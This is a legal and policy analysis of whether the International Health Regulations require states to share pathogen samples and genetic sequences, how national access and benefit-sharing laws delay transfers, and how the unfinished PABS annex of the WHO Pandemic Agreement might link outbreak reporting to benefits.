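Other parts of the IHR give little help. Article 1 defines surveillance as the collection and analysis of "data" and the timely dissemination of "public health information", which seems to treat information as the product of analyzing data. A raw sequence would then be data, and the information would be whatever health officials concluded from it. But the same article defines "personal data" as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", so the drafters did not distinguish the two words consistently. In WHA60.28 the Assembly addressed sequences together with viruses, but only for influenza and only to ask for a review of the documents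 for sharing influenza viruses "and sequencing data".

A laboratory that has sequenced a virus can report much of what matters for public health without sharing the sequence file. It can identify the virus and say which known strains it most resembles and whether it carries a mutation that scientists associate with drug resistance. These are laboratory results however the duty is read, and a state that has them must report them where possible. The file lets other scientists check the findings and design their own tests, and vaccine developers need it too. A government could therefore give a full warning and keep the sequence, though everyone else would have to trust its laboratory.

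Requiring only partial sequences would be an imperfect compromise. Laboratories often identify a virus from a short stretch of its genome, so a rule could require that stretch and leave the rest for negotiation. But a fragment that contains the gene for a vaccine's target protein may be worth nearly as much to a developer as the whole genome.

Article 6.2 also covers only information "available" to the state. If a university or private hospital sequenced the virus without telling the ministry, the duty to report would not cover the sequence until the ministry had it. Scientists also often post sequences to public databases themselves.

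### The proposals of 2022 to 2024

Governments had a chance to settle whether the duty to report covers samples and sequences when they reopened the IHR after COVID-19. They considered more than 300 proposed amendments over eight negotiating sessions, according to Think Global Health. WHO's *Article-by-Article compilation of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2023) lists the proposals on sequences and the governments that made them.

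The United States and New Zealand wanted to add "genetic sequence data" to the list in Article 6.2. Russia proposed "genome sequencing data if available". The European Union asked for epidemiological and clinical data as well as "microbial and genomic data" when the cause was infectious. Even Indonesia proposed adding "genome sequence data". Its proposal did not mention samples, so Indonesia could have supported a duty to share sequences while still claiming control over its viruses.

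Any of these additions would have required a state to share a sequence it had, at least "where possible", since those words apply to the whole list. Malaysia wanted the duty to depend on each state's capacity and "prevailing national legislation", which would have let a parliament exempt its country by passing a law on genetic resources.

The African Group, which negotiates for WHO's African member states, proposed the opposite rule in a new paragraph: "No sharing of genetic sequence data or information shall be required under these Regulations." States would consider sharing sequences only after they had agreed on a mechanism for access and benefit-sharing, and the mechanism was operational and "effective in delivering fair and equitable benefit sharing". The proposal did not specify who would decide when the mechanism had become effective. Even once it had, states would have had no automatic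 duty to share.

This was a tough condition, but it applied only to sequences. The African Group's text left the requirements for 24-hour notification, case counts and laboratory results unchanged. None of the proposals for Article 6 would have let a government delay a notification until it received something in return. In that sense the African Group accepted legal separation, but it disagreed with the United States and the European Union about whether sequences fall under the duty to report or the bargain over samples.

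Under this wording, a government that had identified a new virus by sequencing it might still have argued that the virus's name was itself "genetic sequence … information" and withheld it until it received benefits. A dispute over vaccines would then have delayed the warning. A sentence confirming that findings from a sequence must still be reported would have avoided the problem, and neither side would have given up much.

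Only the European Union proposed adding samples to the duties that follow a notification. Its new paragraph in Article 7 would have obliged states to make "microbial and genetic material and samples" available to WHO within a number of hours that it left blank. The EU said it was not prejudging whether the rule belonged in the IHR or in the pandemic agreement that states were then negotiating. If the wide reading were right and states already had to share samples, the paragraph would have added only a time limit.

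### What the Review Committee advised

In a report that WHO circulated in February 2023, a Review Committee of experts gave technical advice on all the proposals. It said the proposals to require sequences were "generally appropriate" and thought "genetic sequence data if available" was the clearest wording. It also recommended that states design "a coherent, principled, efficient and pragmatic multilateral mechanism" for sequences and benefit-sharing, with attention to the Nagoya Protocol, and it discussed the PIP Framework as an example.

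The experts therefore supported both a duty to share and a system for sharing benefits, but did not say which should come first. The governments disagreed about this. The African Group wanted a working system before any duty, while the United States and New Zealand wanted the duty in Article 6 whether or not a system existed. Perhaps an advisory committee could not have said more without taking sides, but both sides could quote its report in their favor.

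It did point out a practical weakness in the proposals to require sequences. Most sequence sharing already happens through public databases that WHO can read but does not govern, and national authorities are not directly involved, so a duty on states would cover only part of the sharing.

The Committee warned that the European Union's longer list might add to the burden of reporting and "thereby hinder feasibility". Berman and Sharma (2024), in *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, present this as a reservation about sequence data in general, but the Committee was concerned about the EU's combined request for epidemiological, clinical, microbial and genomic data. The difference matters because a warning is supposed to be quick. A sequence that already exists can be attached to an email, while gathering several kinds of clinical and laboratory data may take officials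 days.

The experts were more doubtful about samples. They agreed that samples matter in an event that may be a PHEIC, but thought that transferring them to WHO could raise questions about its mandate, capabilities and liabilities. They considered a deadline in hours impractical given the legal and logistical steps, and preferred "as soon as possible". Benefit-sharing would also need attention in light of the Convention on Biological Diversity and the Nagoya Protocol.

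The Committee's remark that the EU's paragraph was "largely redundant" is poor evidence that Article 6 already covers samples. The Committee gave as its reason that Article 6 already provided for most of the paragraph's effect. But it had just observed that the paragraph introduced samples, which the similar proposals for Article 6 had not included, so the overlap it had in mind was probably the genetic data.

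### What the adopted text requires

Pink Sheet's *WHO Meeting Reveals Differences Over Sharing Of Genomic Data* reported that governments still disagreed at the working group's fourth meeting. According to Berman and Sharma, the group's leadership circulated a draft in April 2024 that mentioned neither sequence data nor benefit-sharing. Negotiators for the pandemic agreement took over the question of access and benefits.

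The final text is in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024). The list in Article 6.2 is unchanged and includes neither sequences nor samples, and Article 7 still requires only "all relevant public health information". The text also omits the African Group's sentence. Because this wording did not change, the question is the same for the United States, which rejected the amendments, as for the states that accepted them.

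States declined both the United States' proposal to add sequences and the African Group's proposal to exempt them. The 2005 wording is therefore unchanged, and the failed amendments do not settle whether states must share sequences. The United States may have made its proposal because it feared that the existing words did not cover sequences, and the African Group because it feared that they did.

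That wording slightly favours a duty to share a sequence that the ministry has, though the duty is disputed for now. A sequence is laboratory information that other countries can use at once to detect the disease. But governments have discussed sequences alongside samples since 2007, and in 2022 a large group of them formally opposed such a duty. A state that withheld a sequence would have a respectable argument, and no court could rule on it unless that state had agreed to arbitration.

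The table shows what a state must give WHO after notifying an event, assuming it has the item. Even the required items are qualified by "where possible".

| Item | Status | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Case counts | Required | Article 6.2 names the "number of cases and deaths". |
| Clinical picture | Required | Article 6.2 names "case definitions" and asks for "sufficiently detailed" information. It does not mention individual patients' records. |
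| Test results | Required | Article 6.2 names "laboratory results". This includes findings that a laboratory draws from a sequence, such as the identity of the virus. |
| Partial sequence | Disputed | Article 6.2 does not name it. It may count as a laboratory result. |
| Full sequence | Disputed | Article 6.2 does not name it. Proposals to add it and a proposal to exempt it both failed. |
| Sample | Not required, on the stronger reading | Articles 6.2 and 7 cover only "public health information". Article 46 requires states to ease the transport of samples, subject to national law. |

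## How countries attach conditions to samples and sequences, and how much time that adds

The IHR probably do not oblige a country to send samples abroad, and governments disagree about whether they oblige it to share sequences. National law therefore decides most of what happens to samples and sequences. A country may require a permit and a contract before a foreign laboratory receives a virus. The drug industry has complained for years that such requirements slow the response to disease, and sometimes they do. The added delay is harder to measure, because samples and sequences also travel slowly when nobody asks for anything in return.

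### From a clinic to a foreign laboratory

In 2012 Ali Mohamed Zaki, an Egyptian doctor working in Saudi Arabia, suspected that an unknown virus had killed one of his patients. He asked the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands for help, and its scientists wanted a small part of the patient's sample. According to Halabi and Katz, in *Viral Sovereignty and Technology Transfer*, Zaki could not keep a live virus cold on the journey. He filtered the patient's sputum, mixed it with laboratory-grown cells, sealed the tube in biohazard packaging and sent it by private carrier at room temperature. The Dutch scientists recovered the live coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS).

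Zaki describes no permit or contract. Halabi and Katz count millions of such transfers in the twentieth century, and customs and import laws rarely interfered with them. A scientist who sent a sample could sometimes expect material or knowledge in return, so some benefits flowed back, but to the scientist rather than the country. But according to Katee and Tiambo's *Discussing the Drawbacks of the Implementation of Access and Benefit Sharing*, researchers applied for patents on viral genomes during the SARS and MERS outbreaks and passed samples on without the provider's consent.

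Under a strict access and benefit-sharing (ABS) law, the same kind of sample goes through more steps. The table shows the steps for sending a patient's swab to a reference laboratory in another country.

| Step | What happens | Would it exist without ABS law? |
|---|---|---|
| Collection and local testing | A clinic takes the swab. A local laboratory tests it and decides that it needs help. | Yes |
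| National permit to release the pathogen | The health ministry or a safety regulator allows the laboratory to hand over dangerous material. | Often, for safety reasons |
| Prior informed consent | The foreign laboratory applies to the national ABS authority and waits for a decision. | No |
| Mutually agreed terms | The two sides negotiate a contract on use and benefits. | No |
| Material transfer agreement | The two laboratories sign terms for this particular material. | Often, though ABS law adds clauses on benefits |
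| Export and import papers | Each country's officials clear the shipment. | Yes, though the exporting country may also ask for the ABS permit |
| Dangerous-goods shipping | A trained shipper packs the sample, and a carrier agrees to take it. | Yes |

*Navigating the policy landscape*, by Ruiyu Geng and Hong Yu of Wuhan University, describes the two steps of access and benefit-sharing (ABS), which are permission and a contract. The applicant may have to name the material, its intended use and the institution that will provide it, and an authority or another rights holder then decides whether to give permission. The contract can set out what the laboratory may do with the virus, whether it may pass the virus on, who owns any invention, and what the country receives. The country may receive money, such as fees and royalties, or training, technology and access to the results.

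A country can combine the agreed terms and the transfer agreement in one document. Negotiating it still takes time because, as Katee and Tiambo note, every party wants to protect its own interests. This is harder with an unknown virus because nobody can yet tell whether it will lead to a vaccine.

The wait gets longer when a laboratory needs viruses from several countries. Developers of a new diagnostic test may want samples from every affected country, and each government can require its own approval. Even if they apply everywhere on the same day, they have to wait for the slowest government.

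Shipping rules apply whatever countries agree about benefits. Infectious material generally has to travel in three layers of packaging, with stricter handling for the most dangerous pathogens, and many samples must stay frozen. Article 46 of the IHR requires states to ease this transport, but subject to national law, so it doesn't override an ABS permit.

### What the treaties leave to each government

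Both ABS steps come from Article 15 of the Convention on Biological Diversity. Access to a genetic resource requires the providing country's prior informed consent, unless that country decides otherwise, and must be on mutually agreed terms. Countries whose companies and scientists use the resource must take measures to share the results and commercial gains fairly with the country that provided it. Governments must also try to make access easier for environmentally sound uses.

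The words "unless that country decides otherwise" allow a country to waive its right under the convention to set conditions, whether for one virus, for an emergency or for all pathogens. Consent belongs to the country that provides the virus, so China could publish its own sequence of the new coronavirus without asking anyone. Some arguments about COVID-19 leave this out. Katee and Tiambo report the view of the head of IFPMA, the international drug industry federation, that China could have negotiated with other countries one by one over the sequence if it had followed the Nagoya Protocol. They add that WHO's policy of sharing data rapidly in an emergency breaches the protocol. The real risk is that the protocol would have supported China if it had chosen to bargain.

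The Nagoya Protocol sets out a procedure for applying Article 15. A country that requires consent must have clear rules and an authority that gives written decisions within a reasonable period. The protocol does not set a number of days, so a country can take three months to decide on an urgent sample without clearly breaching its terms.

Article 8(b), on health emergencies, came from a worry that case-by-case negotiations could hamper access to pathogens when countries need them quickly, as the animal health article explains. The clause covers "present or imminent" emergencies, which a government or an international body may determine, so a country doesn't have to wait for WHO to declare a PHEIC. It calls for quick sharing of benefits, including affordable treatment for people in need, as well as quick access to samples.

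The clause gives a foreign laboratory no right to a sample. It helps only if a country has written a fast procedure into its own law, and even then someone must determine that there is an emergency before the procedure can begin. Doctors collect the first samples of a new disease before anyone knows the disease is new, so the fast procedure is not yet available when those samples are taken.

Under Article 4(4), if countries have agreed on a specialised ABS instrument for a particular resource, and it is consistent with the aims of the convention and the protocol, its rules replace the protocol's for that resource. Governments had influenza in mind as a possible case. Several jurisdictions recognise the 2011 influenza framework as such an instrument, but according to Geng and Yu, the parties have not agreed on a uniform way to recognise one. One country might therefore accept WHO's standard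 contract for a flu virus while another requires a separate agreement.

### The rules in 193 countries

Geng and Yu looked for binding rules on access to pathogens in all 193 member states of the United Nations. They searched three international legal databases and official national sources, left out drafts and repealed laws, and read the full text of the laws they kept. If they could not open a national source, they recorded a gap rather than assume that the country had no law.

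They found that 93 countries have access and benefit-sharing (ABS) rules that cover pathogens, nine have ABS laws that do not, and three are legally unclear. They found no ABS framework in the other 88. Treaty membership is a poor guide to which countries have such rules. In August 2026, 141 of the 193 states belonged to both the biodiversity convention and the Nagoya Protocol, 51 belonged only to the convention, and the United States belonged to neither.

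| Region | UN members | Rules cover pathogens | Condition before access | Prior consent | Mandatory benefit-sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 22 | 22 | 19 | 17 |
| Americas | 35 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Asia | 47 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Europe | 43 | 29 | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| Oceania | 14 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 193 | 93 | 75 | 61 | 55 |

Europe has the most countries with rules that cover pathogens, but more than half of those set no condition before access. Nearly everywhere else, countries that regulate pathogens set conditions that must be met before a sample leaves. The count of countries requiring prior consent includes those that require an equivalent authorisation, but not those that require only a notification. Across all regions, 56 countries require a contract or something comparable.

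National laws differ most over sequences. Of the 93 countries, 21 include sequence information in their rules, 29 expressly exclude it, five may include it and 38 do not mention it. Of the 29 European countries, 24 exclude it and none includes it. Of the 22 African countries, ten include it and none expressly excludes it. The European Union and the African Group divided along much the same lines over the IHR.

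In 82 of the 93 countries, breaking these rules can lead to both financial penalties and criminal liability. A laboratory director who isn't sure whether the law covers a particular virus therefore has good reason to wait for an answer, even if it turns out that no permit was needed.

The study maps legal texts, so it shows where delays could arise but not how long they last. Geng and Yu warn that a written compliance rule does not show how often officials use it or how quickly it operates. A country with a strict law might issue a permit in a day, while one with no ABS law might keep a sample for months. Measuring the delays requires looking at shipments.

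### Arrangements that avoid a new bargain each time

Governments have also tried to agree on terms in advance. The PIP Framework of 2011 covers H5N1 and other influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic. Laboratories in WHO's influenza network exchange these viruses under one standard contract, and outside recipients sign another with WHO. The benefits that outside recipients promise depend on whether they make vaccines, make diagnostic tests or do research, according to ASIL's *International Sharing of Human Pathogens to Promote Global Health Security*. The framework leaves out seasonal influenza, and its standard contracts do not cover sequences.

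The WHO BioHub System, which began in November 2020, is a way to share other pathogens that could cause epidemics. Its first facility opened in May 2021 at the Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland and tested the procedure with variants of the COVID-19 virus. WHO says the system aims for timely sharing between laboratories around the world, but governments don't have to take part.

The Cali Fund, which parties to the biodiversity convention set up in 2024, collects money for the use of genetic sequence data from nature. Companies above a certain size that benefit from the data should pay in, at an indicative rate of 1 per cent of profits or 0.1 per cent of revenue. Where appropriate, at least half of the money should go to needs that indigenous peoples and local communities identify. Nobody has to negotiate over each sequence, but the fund was not designed for pathogens.

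All three keep some form of benefit-sharing but remove at least part of the case-by-case negotiation. The PABS annex would do something similar for pandemic pathogens if governments finish it.

### Influenza viruses that arrived late

Most of the documented delays concern seasonal influenza, which the PIP Framework does not cover. National influenza centres send viruses to a few WHO collaborating centres, and WHO's experts meet twice a year to choose the strains for the next seasonal vaccine. A virus that arrives a week after the meeting comes too late for that choice, so a short delay can have a large effect.

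The most specific figures come from GISAID's *Report on the Public Health Implications of Nagoya Protocol, 13 May 2019* (2019), a critical response to a WHO report. GISAID runs the main database for influenza sequences. It gives these cases:

- In France, ABS law delayed one candidate vaccine virus, a strain that manufacturers can use to make vaccine, by three months before WHO's collaborating centres could ship it.
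- In Switzerland, manufacturers waited three weeks to use another such virus, because nobody was sure how consent worked, who counted as the "user", or whether Swiss law covered seasonal influenza at all.
- In late 2018, several influenza centres in Southeast Asia and South America, which had a long record of sharing on time, held back viruses because of new national ABS laws and missed the vaccine meeting. GISAID does not give the number of days.

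Switzerland required no consent, contract or benefits, but the virus was still delayed by three weeks. It took that long to find out whether the law required anything. A clear sentence in the law, such as an exemption for seasonal influenza, would probably have prevented the whole delay without any country having to give up a claim to benefits.

A critic of the protocol selected these individual cases, and GISAID offered its own way of sharing data as a better model. GISAID also mentions a 30-day delay in choosing one vaccine strain but gives no evidence that ABS law caused it. Katee and Tiambo repeat the French and Swiss cases in almost the same words, so their account is not independent confirmation.

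WHO offered less evidence. Its December 2018 analysis gave two anonymous examples of recent problems with seasonal influenza viruses, according to Intellectual Property Watch (2019). The industry federation IFPMA said in its *Statement 24 May 2019* (2019) that WHO's collaborating centres had reported "several instances" in which countries delayed or stopped sending seasonal viruses and cited ABS law. WHO's two examples may well be among GISAID's cases and IFPMA's instances, in which case the three organisations were describing the same few events.

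WHO later surveyed governments, laboratories and others about sharing pathogens in general, and presented the results in January 2021. According to *Item 16.1 Influenza preparedness*, a briefing by the health activist network People's Health Movement, some respondents said samples arrived late, partly because of national laws based on the Nagoya principles. WHO attributed some of the barriers to unfamiliarity with the rules, differing expectations and the lack of a clear way to negotiate. But few replied, particularly among governments, and countries that had blocked shipments had little reason to say so, so the survey can't show how common the delays were.

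People's Health Movement supports the Nagoya Protocol and objects to how others have used these reports. Its *14.4 The public health implications of implementation of the Nagoya Protocol* (2021) argues that the delays affected only seasonal influenza, and that "no delays have been identified during pandemic influenza" because the PIP Framework exists. The distinction between seasonal and pandemic viruses is fair, and critics often blur it. The claim about pandemics is much weaker, because no influenza pandemic had occurred between the framework's adoption in 2011 and the statement.

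There are also counterexamples among viruses that could cause a pandemic. Katee and Tiambo cite China's refusal in 2018 to share samples of H7N9 avian influenza, despite repeated requests from the United States and the United Kingdom. China gave no explanation, so nobody can attribute the refusal to ABS law, but the framework did not prevent it. People's Health Movement's own later briefing cites a WHO report of instances in which national ABS rules may have affected the sharing of seasonal and potentially pandemic influenza viruses.

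A fall in shipments isn't good evidence of whether conditions on samples slow sharing. In January 2017 WHO said that countries were sharing fewer physical influenza viruses, while an independent mechanism for sharing virus sequences reported that its traffic was growing. Intellectual Property Watch (2017) suggested that countries might be using sequences in place of samples. If so, some of the missing shipments were no longer needed.

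### Other outbreaks and other complaints

Outside influenza, the record consists mostly of refusals and complaints, with few figures. During the Zika epidemic, Brazil's export restrictions prevented the sharing of well-characterised samples, according to *International Biological Reference Preparations for Epidemic Infectious Diseases*. Such samples go into reference preparations, the common standards that laboratories use to compare their tests. Without these standards, two laboratories can measure the same patient's antibodies and get results that can't be compared.

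Knauf, Abel and Hallmaier-Wacker (2019) wrote in *The Nagoya protocol and research on emerging infectious diseases* that, in their experience at a German research institute, the protocol seemed to have created new barriers to depositing samples and obtaining sequences. They noted that most microorganisms are widespread and have no monetary value. In those cases the paperwork has no benefit to protect, though a country can't always tell in advance which microbes will prove valuable.

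Covington's *New report shows that politicization of sharing pathogens undermines global health security* (2023) describes a larger study in which the law firm interviewed and surveyed public health experts. The study found growing "politicization" of access to samples and sequences and traced it to national access and benefit-sharing (ABS) rules. IFPMA paid for the study, though Covington says the federation had no access to the data and no part in the writing. Interviews and surveys can show that people who work with pathogens find the rules burdensome, but they are a poor way to measure how many days the rules add.

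In 2009, before the protocol, WHO's collaborating centres passed the pandemic influenza virus to the laboratories that prepare vaccine strains within days of receiving it, according to *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines*. The same review describes a newer requirement for companies to reach a bilateral agreement within three months of receiving a virus, and raises the concern that this could slow access. On that description, though, the company already has the virus when the three months begin, so it could start work while negotiating. The French delay was worse because it came before the virus was shipped.

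The evidence shows only that ABS law has delayed particular influenza viruses by three weeks to three months, and that some shipments did not happen. No average can be given because nobody has published a count of all the requests in a given year and the share that ABS law delayed.

### How long sequences take to reach a database

Sequences are much easier to study because GISAID records each sample's collection date and the sequence's submission date, so researchers can calculate the delay between them.

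*Geographical and temporal distribution of SARS-CoV-2 clades in the WHO European Region* measured this lag for the first half-year of COVID-19. *Evaluating Data Sharing of SARS-CoV-2 Genomes for Molecular Epidemiology* compared monthly averages across six continents. *Sentinel Surveillance System Implementation and Evaluation for SARS-CoV-2 Genomic Data* covered Washington State before and after it set up a regular sequencing programme in March 2021. *Building up a genomic surveillance platform for SARS-CoV-2* reported on a collaboration between laboratories in the global North and South. For comparison, *Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy* measured the lag for the seasonal influenza virus H3N2 in the year before the pandemic.

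| Setting | Sequences | Time from collection to database |
|---|---|---|
| European Region, January to July 2020 | About 39,000 from 35 countries | Median 40 days; 8% within two weeks, 0.6% within one week |
| Six continents, 2020 | Genomes in GISAID | Monthly averages from over 100 days to a year |
| Six continents, 2021 | Genomes in GISAID | Averages fell below 100 days |
| Washington State, 2020 | Genomes from the state | Monthly medians between 23 days (February) and 98 days (October) |
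| Washington State, 2021, after the new programme | Genomes from the state | Median 26 days in August and 15 in December |
| North–South collaboration, up to April 2023 | Genomes from the project | Median 36 days |
| Seasonal influenza H3N2, 2019 | 11,222 worldwide | Median 74 days, mean 98; 11% within four weeks |

Washington State is a useful comparison because the United States is party to neither biodiversity treaty, and a sample sent from a clinic to a laboratory in the same state crosses no border. Its median delay still reached 98 days in October 2020, which ABS law can't explain. The median fell to 15 days after the state began regular sequencing, though the programme may not account for all of the improvement, since laboratories on every continent became faster in 2021.

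The European evidence is similar. Most European countries whose ABS rules cover pathogens exclude sequences from them, yet only one sequence in twelve appeared within two weeks of collection. The comparison is rough because the mapping shows national laws as they stood in 2026, not in 2020, and WHO's European Region is larger than the Europe that Geng and Yu counted. Even so, benefit-sharing is very unlikely to be the main cause of a 40-day median delay.

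These intervals measure how old the information is when others receive it, which matters for tracking variants, but they don't show that anyone was withholding anything. A laboratory that takes a year-old swab out of the freezer, sequences it and publishes the result the same afternoon appears in the data with a lag of a year. This probably explains part of the long averages for 2020, when many places had patients before they had sequencing machines. Such delays can also pull the mean far above the median, as a minority of very late sequences did for influenza.

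Money and staff seem to matter a great deal. The European study presented its results as evidence that, with enough resources, countries can sequence and analyse a new virus in real time. The North–South collaboration reported "mixed success" in sharing quickly and thought that countries with strong public health systems might manage collection and sequencing more easily.

Scientists may also hold a sequence back until they have published a paper on it, for fear that someone who can analyze it faster will publish first. This would lengthen the time between sequencing and upload, but so would a backlog, missing patient details or slow ministry approval, and the dates in a database don't show which of these caused a delay. Publication motives may plausibly delay sequences more than ABS law does, but we can't tell from these figures.

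### Where the days go

Averages for a whole continent also don't show where the time is spent. *Implementation of genomic surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 in the Caribbean* timed each stage separately. One laboratory in Trinidad and Tobago sequenced 3,610 samples from its own country and others in the region, and 3,459 of them had exact collection and arrival dates.

The laboratory received 70.8 per cent of samples from Trinidad and Tobago within a week of collection, while most of those from elsewhere took two weeks or more. It processed and sequenced 82.2 per cent of samples within two weeks of receiving them. Within a week of sequencing, it reported 84.7 per cent of results to the ministry or regional agency that had sent the sample. Sequences took longer to reach GISAID. Only 13.5 per cent did so within a week of being generated, and 67.2 per cent took more than three weeks, though the share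 that arrived within three weeks rose over time.

The table shows this as a timeline for one hypothetical sample from outside Trinidad and Tobago. The days in the third column are illustrative, but they fit what the study found for most samples at each stage.

| Stage | What the study found | Illustrative length | Day on which it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the clinic to the laboratory abroad | Most took two weeks or more | 16 days | 16 |
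| Processing and sequencing | 82.2% within two weeks | 10 days | 26 |
| Report to the health authority | 84.7% within one week of sequencing | 5 days | 31 |
| Upload to GISAID | 67.2% more than three weeks after sequencing | 24 days, counted from sequencing | 50 |

In this example, the sample spends 16 days travelling and ten in the laboratory, and the finished sequence is then unavailable to the rest of the world for another 24. The home country's health authority has the result on day 31, and everyone else gets the sequence on day 50. Nearly half of the delay comes after the scientific work has ended, and in principle that part is the easiest to shorten.

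The study also offers rough evidence that foreign governments' conditions did not cause the slow uploads, because sequences from other countries took about as long to reach GISAID as those from Trinidad and Tobago. Transporting samples across a border does seem to have added at least a week. That delay includes flights during a pandemic and customs as well as any permits, so ABS law can have caused at most part of it.

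If the country where the patient lives requires an ABS permit before the sample can travel, a delay as long as the Swiss one (21 days) would raise the illustrative total from 50 days to 71, with the permit taking about 30 per cent of that time. A delay as long as the French one (about 90 days) would raise the total to about 140 days, with the permit taking nearly two-thirds. The Swiss and French cases both concerned vaccine viruses at a later stage, so these figures only indicate the scale, but they show that an ABS delay can easily be the longest single step.

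A permit adds its full processing time only when everything else has to wait for it, so a country can avoid most of the delay without giving up its claim. It could process the permit while the local laboratory is still testing, or let the virus be sent for diagnosis and settle commercial terms afterwards.

Ordinary delays come mostly from transport, laboratory capacity and slow uploading, and ABS law adds rarer delays that can be much longer. Averages leave out the longest delays, because a sample that a government refuses to send has no arrival date and a sequence that nobody uploads has no lag to measure. Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 viruses to WHO in late 2006, and governments took more than four years to agree on the PIP Framework, which addressed its complaint. A study based on database dates would not include a virus that never left Indonesia during those years.

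## How the Pandemic Agreement's unfinished annex could join reporting to benefits

Governments kept the argument over access and benefits out of the 2024 IHR amendments and now have to settle it in the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). A 2026 draft of the annex covers more than samples and sequences. It also contains a notice to WHO and a duty to provide public health information, and both would become part of a system that trades pathogens for benefits. Depending on how a few lines are worded, a government in a dispute over vaccines could gain an argument for withholding an outbreak warning that it now owes unconditionally.

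### What Article 12 offers in return for pathogens

Under Article 12 of the agreement, governments would share dangerous pathogens and their sequences quickly, and, "on an equal footing", the companies and laboratories that use them would share the benefits quickly and fairly.

The most valuable benefit would come from contracts between WHO and the makers of vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. In a pandemic emergency, a higher level of alert than an ordinary PHEIC, each company would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its real-time production. The company would donate at least 10 per cent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 per cent for WHO at "affordable prices", according to The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper that quoted the agreed text.

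Suppose a company makes ten million doses of a pandemic vaccine each week. The target for WHO would be two million, and the company would donate at least one million of them. WHO would receive its doses during production, so it would not have to wait until the company had filled richer buyers' orders.

The IGWG Bureau's *Draft PABS Annex text* (2026), which the officers running the negotiations prepared in March, sets a firm minimum only for the donation and lets the remaining percentage vary with each company's nature and capacity. Even without an emergency, companies would pay an annual contribution and choose at least two further kinds of help to provide, such as training, joint research or licences for manufacturers in developing countries.

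Benefits would be smaller in a PHEIC that falls short of a pandemic emergency. For that case the draft lists "options", such as supplying products at affordable prices "where available". At the World Health Assembly of May 2026, Namibia objected to putting such wording next to an unqualified "shall" for countries that provide pathogens, according to Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79*, a report for the advocacy group Third World Network. The contrast is accurate for the PHEIC clause, though the draft also uses "shall" for what companies owe in a pandemic emergency. By July, delegates supported some minimum share of production during a PHEIC, but few wanted a single fixed percentage, according to *Pre-IGWG7 informals outcomes* (2026), the negotiators' own summary of two weeks of informal talks.

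A company that never signs a contract owes WHO nothing under these terms. In July negotiators were still discussing what might persuade companies to sign, including legal certainty, research funding and help with clinical trials. Some delegations doubted that access to pathogens would be enough, because companies can often get the same material or sequence elsewhere.

Governments also read "equal footing" in different ways. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, wants the duties to share pathogens and to share benefits to be equally binding. *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System Implementing the Equal Footing Requirement* (South Centre, 2026) argues that the annex cannot oblige states to share pathogens while letting the users of those pathogens decide whether to join. Even if both duties were binding, a state could still have to give a laboratory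 its virus while it pursued a company that had broken its contract. The African Group goes further and calls access and benefits "two inseparable pillars" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). On that view, a state could claim that it may stop sharing when the benefits stop. That would affect outbreak warnings only if the annex treats a warning as part of access.

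### The talks after November 2026

Under the World Health Assembly's 2025 resolution, the agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex, which the resolution requested by May 2026. Negotiators missed that date because the groups of countries still disagreed too much. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, places many developing and emerging economies, represented by the African Group and the Group for Equity, on one side and several industrialised countries, including EU members, on the other.

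The Assembly gave negotiators another year and left room for a special session in 2026. Adoption in 2026 is no longer realistic, because the November round produced no finished text and the next round begins in January. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (Rebel News, 2026) gives the dates of the 2027 rounds as 11 to 15 January, 15 to 19 February and 15 to 25 March. Rebel News is a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, but Boursorama gives the same months. Boursorama also reports that the November round made progress on access to pathogens and on sharing benefits within a legally binding system.

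If the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027 as planned, states would still have to ratify the agreement before it bound them. Until it enters into force, the IHR and national ABS laws govern outbreaks. If a pandemic emergency begins before then, the resolution only urges states to follow the agreement.

The hardest disagreement is about when a company must sign its contract. Many developing countries want the signature before the company receives anything. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the start of the September round asked for contracts. High-income countries tend to prefer voluntary and flexible commitments and worry that rigid obligations would discourage research, according to the Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2026), a publication of the Geneva Graduate Institute. In July,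 negotiators could still choose to require a signature before access, require only a promise to sign later, or require neither. The March draft takes the middle option and would let a laboratory outside WHO's network receive a virus after committing to sign.

The African Group wants companies to sign contracts early, and called it "procrastination" to wait until they have finished and patented their products. It has a good reason, since a government has little left to bargain with once a company has the virus and a working vaccine. But if a contract takes weeks to negotiate, companies could wait weeks for the virus. Standard terms that companies accept before any outbreak would avoid most of that delay, and governments on both sides seem willing to discuss them.

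### What a country must do when it finds a pathogen

In September 2026 the negotiators took up what a country should do once it detects a pathogen with pandemic potential. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, another report for Third World Network, found apparent convergence on four steps:

1. The country identifies the pathogen and assesses the risk.
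2. It notifies WHO.
3. Laboratories or other bodies that it has authorised make the materials and sequence information available.
4. Each sample and sequence carries a persistent identifier, a code that stays with it so that others can trace its use.

Governments did not agree that these steps would be legal obligations. According to Ramakrishnan, whether they become obligations will depend on the conditions and benefits the system ends up offering. One delegate from a developing country said that as long as developed countries refuse access contracts and benefits at an early stage, "we will not be able to take obligations" to share materials and sequences. The delegate did not mention the notice to WHO, but it is one of the four steps, so it would also become conditional if governments made the whole list conditional on benefits.

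Third World Network campaigns for developing countries' interests and relied on unnamed delegates, so its account needs checking. The IGWG Bureau's draft, written six months earlier, supports most of the four steps. After a country identifies a pathogen and makes an "initial national risk assessment", the draft requires the country to send materials to a laboratory in WHO's network, "notify WHO thereof", upload the sequence and attach identifiers. *Pre-IGWG7 informals outcomes* confirms that delegations widely regard the identifiers as useful.

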